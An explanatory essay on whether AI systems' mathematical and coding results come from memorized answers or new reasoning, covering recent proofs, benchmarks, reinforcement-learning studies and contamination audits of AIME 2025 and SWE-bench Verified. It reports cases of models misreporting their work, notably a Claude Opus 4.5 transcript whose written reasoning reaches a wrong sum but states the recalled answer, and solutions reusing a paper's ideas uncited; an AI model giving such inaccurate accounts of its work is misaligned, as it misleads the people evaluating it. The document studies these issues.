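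Tao also started a public page that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. Scientific American, citing that page, reports that AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved" in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding existing papers. In many other cases, models pieced together known theorems. Quanta Magazine gives a more precise count from a Google DeepMind team, which ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team reported new solutions to four and forgotten published solutions to nine, so the first premise was false for 9 of the 13 problems it settled.

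### Four results from autumn 2026

The first premise, that no solution had already been published, is much safer for famous problems. A published proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly have been noticed, but a published solution to a minor Erdős problem could be overlooked because few specialists may ever have looked at the problem.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), he says he discovered it "working with Claude". He published the proof, which is more than 250,000 pages long, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge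 as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude evidently did much of the work, but this account doesn't show which of the main ideas came from Alpöge.

In an earlier attempt with less guidance, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August but made progress on a related question. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Anthropic reports that Claude, drawing on decades of earlier research, raised the share of zeros proved to be on that line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, and the people supervising it offered little more than encouragement. These failed ideas look like part of a search, which a model recalling a finished proof would not have needed.

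In October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 凤凰网 reports that the model's proof works in every dimension and relies on a new auxiliary differential equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, in all dimensions. The model could have learned from the 2025 human proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, but no proof for higher dimensions existed for it to recall. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts raw research data, and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

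The other two results are about algorithms. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that no algorithm could substantially beat running times of about n² and n³, respectively. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement gives a speedup of only about 1.01 times, ignoring constants, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

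In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the smallest total edge weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. Researchers have little reason to give away credit for their own ideas, so this statement is better evidence for the second premise than a similar one from an AI company would be.

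### Known methods and new ideas

These four results rule out recall of a finished solution, but not heavy use of known methods. The recent records for elliptic curves illustrate the difference. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how rich it is in rational solutions, meaning those that are whole numbers or fractions. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32. No model could have remembered the new curves, because nobody had found them, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine explains in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

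Applying a known method to a new problem is a real ability, not harmful contamination. But a model that can only recombine published methods won't solve problems that need an idea nobody has published.

In some cases, a model's solution closely follows a single earlier paper. First Proof, a project founded by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the contributor's published proof of an analogous result. Several solutions reused the earlier paper's terms, and even its labels, without citing it. Nobody had published a solution to the problem, and the systems wrote their own, but the decisive part came from an existing proof. The systems may have remembered that proof, or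 they may have looked it up, since the test allowed some fetching of papers.

The solution to Erdős's unit distance problem was less predictable. Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians generally believed him. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The tools were known, but there was little reason in the literature to use them here, or even to doubt the conjecture.

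Repeated attempts at the same problem can also help distinguish recall from reasoning, because a model with one memorized solution would probably repeat it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra several times on some open Erdős problems. Problem 74 concerns coloring infinite networks so that linked points have different colors. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colors even if every finite part needed only two after a few links were removed, however few. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in all six attempts, with three distinct arguments across the six proofs. Its four proofs of problem 126 also used three distinct arguments. However, its two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same, and Adamczewski and Bloom stress that this comparison is preliminary.

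Less famous problems often need less invention. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly chose 200 conjectures from recent math papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol. They passed the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then passed what remained to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the same model. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review, the models classified about 60% as off the shelf, meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. Counterexamples from the third round typically needed a less obvious choice or a more involved argument.

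For some of the counterexamples, the model solved an easier problem than the one intended. One refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another used a graph with a single vertex, which the model itself labeled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who wrote these conjectures probably forgot to exclude such cases.

Judging how new an idea is takes time, and poor citations make it harder. In First Proof's third batch of problems (October 2026), reviewers found the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions. A more direct test would be to withhold a known human method and check whether a model reinvents it, as Epoch AI has done for AI research.

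### How often models fail

Announced solutions don't provide a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's objection that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao adds that announcements often leave out the cost and the amount of human help.

OpenAI did disclose how many problems it attempted for a large release in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an internal model produced 372 results from about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the results (about 234) as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from one AI agent given one prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much mathematical help the other prompts contained.

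Other researchers have chosen a list of problems in advance and reported the failures too:

| Problems | Number attempted | Number solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | about 234 in full | 6% |
| Erdős problems written in Lean | 353 | 9 | 3% |
| Conjectures about integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Random recent conjectures | 200 | 105 that passed AI review | 53% |
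| First Proof, third batch, GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The second and third rows come from a Google DeepMind study, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). Lean confirmed every proof, but it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, which may differ from the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine Erdős statements covered parts or variants of seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

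Much of the variation in the table comes from how researchers chose the problems. Bloom picked the FrontierMath Erdős problems from the 652 still open on his site because they seemed the hardest and most interesting. Unlike the private FrontierMath problems described earlier, none had a known solution. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a leading journal. First Proof's problems also come from research, but the contributors had already found proofs of at most 12 pages. The random conjectures came from papers published in 2026, so few people may have tried to refute them.

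In FrontierMath Erdős, each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only a library of 476,000 math papers from 2022 or earlier. It had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean.

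First Proof avoids that difficulty by having experts grade ordinary written proofs. *First Proof* (2026), the project's founding paper, introduced ten problems as an informal experiment, with the answers encrypted. From the second batch on, the organizers ran the systems themselves, and two or three experts graded each solution without knowing which system wrote it. At least one system solved 7 of the 10 problems in that batch. For three problems, some systems found arguments that differed from the human proof. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

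The third batch penalized incorrect solutions and scored blank ones zero, which discouraged bluffing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed. Each batch had 10 problems, so its success rate would be imprecise even without those changes.

### How much computation the solutions needed

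Researchers can't easily tell how much of a research result comes from test-time compute. They can ask a model to give a number without reasoning first, but a proof is itself written reasoning, so for proofs they can only reduce the time or money spent on running the model. Few of the announced results included such a comparison.

The repeated attempts in FrontierMath Erdős give a rough measure of how success depends on computation. GPT-6 Astra's six solutions to problem 74 cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. Two of them would have finished under a $100 limit and four under a $200 limit, although the model could see its remaining budget and might have worked differently with a smaller one. It also solved three further problems outside the official benchmark results, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. More computation clearly helped, but some of it may have gone into writing the proof in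 Lean rather than finding it.

First Proof's second batch suggests the same thing. When the organizers screened the problems, versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit solved none of the 10. In the test itself, the four systems tested had up to 24 hours and together solved 7. Three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organizers hadn't been able to use for screening, so the systems may have had better models as well as more time.

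In the third batch, First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 7 problems for $36, while a harness called ProofCouncil solved 9 for $1,888. ProofCouncil used GPT-6 Astra and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), so those models may have contributed to the two extra solutions along with the additional computation. A harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors on every problem. More test-time compute helped only when the underlying model was good enough to use it.

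## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Developers teach models to use test-time compute well mainly through reinforcement learning. A base model, which has had only pretraining, usually scores much lower on math tests than the same model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, made it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, or brought out answers it had memorized in pretraining.

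### One round of training

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Suppose the model gets the book problem and writes eight solutions. A program compares each final answer with 160 and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then scores each solution against the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the two correct solutions more probable and those in the other six less probable.

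The program checks only the answer, so a recalled 160 gets the same reward as a calculated one. If all eight answers are wrong, no solution scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore has to build on solutions the model already writes occasionally. New abilities are still possible, because after thousands of small changes a model may write solutions it would almost never have written at the start.

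### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with useless rewards in place of correct ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
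| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about which solutions are correct. Even if most of the rewarded solutions are correct, so are most of the penalized ones.

The useless rewards barely improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, correct rewards clearly helped Qwen more than the other rewards did. The other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

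### A low starting score

Much of the puzzle comes from the 49.4%. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard text that marks up a conversation. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% before any reinforcement learning. The coin flips brought it to 70.8%, so they did no more than a plainer prompt would have done. Correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, which is about 6 points above the plain-prompt score, not 29. (The two teams used different settings, so these differences are approximate.)

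Other changes to the prompt had similar effects. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by Shao's team, reports that the model scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with the default one. Making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticize the baselines in several papers of this kind, argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with worked examples, which requires no training.

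The Python sentence helps because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is good at what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model writes a program and then predicts its output without running it. Before training, it did this for 65% of MATH-500 questions and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that used code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

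Code doesn't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from responses containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still helped about as much on MATH-500. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect any real improvement in capability.

### How random rewards could favor old habits

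Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of the coin flips to clipping, which in GRPO typically sets limits 20% above and below a token's current probability. Once the probability has moved past either limit, rewards or penalties that would push it further are ignored, but those that would bring it back still apply.

In Wu and colleagues' example, a token with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so it can drift past either one. A token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping can only push it up. Over many updates, random rewards would strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues think this is mainly code, while Wu and colleagues think it is memorized answers.

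Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, doubt that clipping is the cause. In their experiments, it affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens, and random rewards often raised scores when clipping was off. They calculate that the ordinary updates are at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. But under random rewards the ordinary updates average out to zero, so a much smaller correction could still add up if it always went in the same direction.

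Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of G attempts are correct, they estimate the average damage as n(G − n)/G. With 16 attempts, the estimate is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are correct, but it is also 3 when only 4 are correct. In every case, it equals the whole learning signal that correct rewards would have supplied. The formula therefore measures the learning signal a model misses when rewards are random, and doesn't explain why its score goes up.

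They also found gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before training became unstable and its score collapsed. This gain is weak evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues describe both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 as contaminated on MATH-500.

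### RandomCalculation

To test whether random rewards work without memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems after Qwen2.5's release. Their dataset, RandomCalculation, has problems with 1 to 20 steps. One five-step example is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.000365…

A model would almost never match all the decimals, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. If a is the model's answer and b is the correct one, the reward is essentially

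r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

An answer of 8,586 earns more than 0.999, while 8,600 earns just under 0.5.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards raised its score steadily, until it exceeded the best score among 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, made performance collapse. Even with correct rewards, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never exceeded the best score among 16 attempts it made before training.

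The scores are average rewards, not shares of correct answers, so some of the improvement may come from greater precision. Beating the original model's best of 16 attempts also doesn't show that the original would have failed with 256 attempts. Still, the experiment is good evidence that correct rewards can improve a model's arithmetic on problems it can't have memorized.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination. Their experiment makes this more likely, but novelty is not the only difference between RandomCalculation and MATH-500. MATH-500 problems often leave a choice of method, so a habit such as setting the problem up in code can make a large difference, whereas the arithmetic expressions in RandomCalculation already specify every operation.

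Under Wu and colleagues' account of clipping, random rewards should strengthen tokens the model is already confident about, whether that confidence comes from a memorized answer or a well-practiced skill. They report that token probabilities are typically around 50% on ten-step RandomCalculation problems, so under that account random rewards should do little there even if contamination is irrelevant.

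They also compared the model's responses before and after training with random rewards. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on five-step arithmetic. They interpret the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. But correct rewards gave nearly the same figures, 0.56 and 0.23, so the overlap may depend mostly on the type of problem. A fairer control would use new problems similar to MATH-500 in style and difficulty.

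### Random rewards on new word problems

Random rewards sometimes help on new problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated school word problems and trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development. One was saved early in mid-training, when the developers add more curated, task-focused data. It scored 13.5% at first and gained an average of 26.8 points across eight runs with random rewards. Four runs reached 59.0% to 77.5%. Memorized answers can't explain these gains, because a program had just generated the problems.

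The effect was erratic across 12 versions from mid-training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve the math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned mathematics from meaningless questions, so the training must have made it better at using skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may only be a more reliable way of producing answers. The best-run scores also overstate the benefit of random rewards, because choosing the best run requires an answer key.

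*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the cause of the Qwen gains unsettled, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. Models with public training data could help settle the question. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on one such model, describes a reinforcement learning dataset that the developers checked against the pretraining and mid-training data to remove overlaps.

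### Looking for recall inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with wrong answers went on, the model got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo 2 got worse at both. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Qwen was forming a shortcut from the questions to memorized answers.

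In one study, researchers labeled a question "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. By swapping activations between the original and trained models, they traced the memorization shortcut to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of those layers, accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on the newer LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

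The "leaked" label is a weak point, because switching to code or a better format can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The original model scored 78% on the leaked questions, although by definition it had once got them wrong, so some of the labels must reflect chance or differences in setup.

In a later test, the researchers suppressed 50 neurons whenever a detector found signs of the shortcut. The detector flagged 79 of 128 leaked questions, and the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench didn't change, but the detector flagged none of those problems, so the neurons were never suppressed there. The experiments suggest that recall contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but they don't show that it produced most of them.

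### Counting solvable problems with pass@k

Even with correct rewards, a higher score may only mean that the model is more reliable. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@1 is 0.2. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

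Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, coding and problems with images. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from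 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve, but often reduces the range of problems they can solve. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two AIME problems. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k.

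Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024.

Contamination could also inflate a base model's score over 256 attempts, because each attempt is another chance to recall the answer. This is a concern for MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but less so for Minerva Math, where two smaller Qwen2.5 models could each complete only one of the 272 questions when given the first 60% of the text. The pattern also appeared on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

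A high pass@256 isn't much use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. A model that gets the answer right on the first attempt is better in practice, even if its base model could have found the answer in more attempts.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

Training can also take a model past its base model's limit by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem in 0.08% of attempts, and its pass@256 is about 18%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem in 36% of attempts. The trained model is then more likely to succeed in one attempt than the base model is in 256, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

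Wu and colleagues explain their arithmetic result by suggesting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already accurate on single steps and that correct rewards helped it combine them into longer calculations. Such training depends on what the model has already learned. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, an early version of OLMo 2 scored 97.5% on questions that required one or two lookups among invented facts, where guessing would score 25%. It scored only 8.5% on arithmetic word problems.

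Other researchers report that longer or differently designed training can extend a model's range. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) cites ProRL, a method that trains for much longer, limits how far the model drifts and periodically resets the reference point for that limit. ProRL's developers found that the trained model produced solutions they could not get by sampling the base model, especially on tasks where the base model was weak. The paper also cites work on theorem proving that gives extra reward to unlikely correct solutions, which counters GRPO's tendency to reinforce what is already probable.

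*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides teacher guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. This is evidence that RLVR can be part of a process that extends the range of problems a model can solve. But some of the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from a stronger model.

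### Rerunning published results

Many published gains come from unequal comparisons, such as pass@k for the trained model against pass@1 for its base model. Tu and colleagues reran several well-known trained models with the same prompts, answer checker and sampling budget, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. These are some of the results:

| Trained model | Test | Published score | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
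| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Polaris-7B | AMC 2023 | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Nemotron-1.5B (trained with ProRL) | AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 33.9% |

Of the 14 rerun scores, 8 fell and 6 rose, and the average drop was about 2 points. Tu and colleagues say that several well-known gains shrink or disappear under equal conditions. The rerun scores alone don't establish this, because they don't include the base models, but they show that a published AIME score can be off by more than the improvement it is meant to demonstrate.

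Tu and colleagues also recommend screening every benchmark for contamination, using partial questions and other methods, and including at least one clean test. In their own screen, they reached the same conclusion as Wu and colleagues about MATH-500 and found no consistent advantage for Qwen models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

Scores can also rise because a model stops declining to answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the drop in unanswered questions, since a version fine-tuned on written reasoning left almost the same number unanswered.

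### Gains on new problems at equal budgets

When a model gets one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning with correct rewards produces large gains on new problems. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, OLMo 2 solved 2.5% of the generated word problems at the end of pretraining, and RLVR raised that by an average of 79.5 percentage points. The training and test problems came from the same generator, so some of the gain may be specific to that type of problem. DeepSeek-R1's lead over V3 on the 2025 contests is evidence of broader improvement, although R1 used more computation for the same number of attempts because it writes much more in each one.

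Fewer of the gains from RLVR remain when the base model gets many attempts. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its own earlier best-of-16 score on new arithmetic problems, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook the trained ones on the recent coding problems when given enough attempts. The evidence that RLVR alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve is still limited to particular models and training methods.

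Most of these controlled comparisons use open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their frontier models, so outsiders can't give them 256 attempts at a new test and see how much of the gain from reinforcement learning remains.

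## How developers examined AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified

Unlike outsiders, developers can search their frontier models' training data and read the models' full written reasoning. Anthropic did both after Claude Opus 4.5 gave some odd answers to AIME problems.

### A right answer after a wrong calculation

In one AIME 2025 problem, the solver must find the probability that a randomly chosen subset of the divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has a least common multiple of 2025. The answer is m + n, where m/n is that probability in lowest terms.

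Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset qualifies if it contains at least one multiple of 3⁴ and at least one multiple of 5². Twelve of the divisors aren't multiples of 3⁴, ten aren't multiples of 5², and eight aren't multiples of either, so the number of qualifying subsets is

2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, and the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

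In a transcript that Anthropic published in the Opus 4.5 system card, the model also got 27,904. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the formula had already excluded, leaving 27,903/32,768. That fraction is in lowest terms, so the last step was to add 27,903 and 32,768. The sum is 60,671, which can't be the right answer because AIME answers never exceed 999, but the model wrote that the sum was 237.

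Anthropic thinks this suggests memorization. A lucky guess is very unlikely, at about 1 in 1,000, but it is harder to rule out that the model computed the right answer internally while its written reasoning went wrong. The model had already written 27,904 and 32,768, and dividing each by 256 and adding the results gives 237. That takes three operations. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of the random expressions with five to seven operations without writing any steps.

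The training data makes recall the more likely explanation. Anthropic found that it contained rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models, all of which the filters described earlier had missed. The model's public web data ran to May 2025, about three months after the contest.

Changing 2025 to 675 (3³ × 5²) in the problem would have been a more direct test. The same method would then give 53/64 and an answer of 117, so a model that still answered 237 would almost certainly be recalling the original.

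Anthropic reports unfaithful reasoning like this on "some" AIME questions but gives no count or corrected score. The case is good evidence that the model recalled at least one answer, but it doesn't show how much recall added to the AIME score. It also shows that answers can leak in a way contest organizers can't control, since anyone who tests a model on a new exam and posts its solutions online creates more copies. Anthropic asks people who publish such responses to include canary strings.

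### What SWE-bench Verified tests

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own code change, called a patch. The developers' accepted fix is called the gold patch.

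The model's patch must then pass every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that everything else still works.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discard the faulty ones. The tasks come from only 12 projects, whose code, release notes and fixes are all public. AI developers commonly train on such material.

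By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

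In 49 of the tasks, the tests reject working solutions that don't match a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool display Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention. For example, one issue describes a missing root in a function for modular arithmetic, but the developers' patch fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

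These flaws make memory more valuable. A good programmer can solve an issue without having seen the fix if the issue describes everything the tests check. But skill may not be enough when the tests require a name that the issue doesn't mention, whereas a model that has memorized the project's later code can supply it.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it was working on might be older. Django's developers did add the parameter in version 4.1. The reasoning helped the model apply a fact it had memorized.

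A programmer who knows Django well might also remember `edit_only`, and knowing a library is useful in real work. But the task was to write code that didn't yet exist in the version provided. With a new issue, there is no later release to remember, so a success like this is weak evidence of how well the model would do on one.

### Getting models to reproduce the fixes

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and 15 turns to try different prompts. It could also write the opening words of a model's reply. A judge model rated how much specific information the models revealed. For the cases with the strongest signs of memorization, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had itself revealed too much.

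The best published example of memorized recall is from Gemini. Given only a task's identification number, it described the issue (usernames could end in a line break), the corrected pattern for valid usernames, and the exact line numbers of the change. None of these details can be inferred from the number alone.

GPT-5.2 got a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It responded with the two lines that Django's developers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function. They came before the code that looks for a username stored under another field name, so its version would reject any login that supplied the username that way. The model had memorized much of the fix, but it would have needed to notice and correct this mistake to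 solve the task.

The example from Opus 4.5 clearly shows that the model had memorized part of Astropy, an astronomy library, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had memorized the fix. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code before the fix, and a model taking the test would see them anyway. GPT-5's prompt had also described the behavior that the fix removed.

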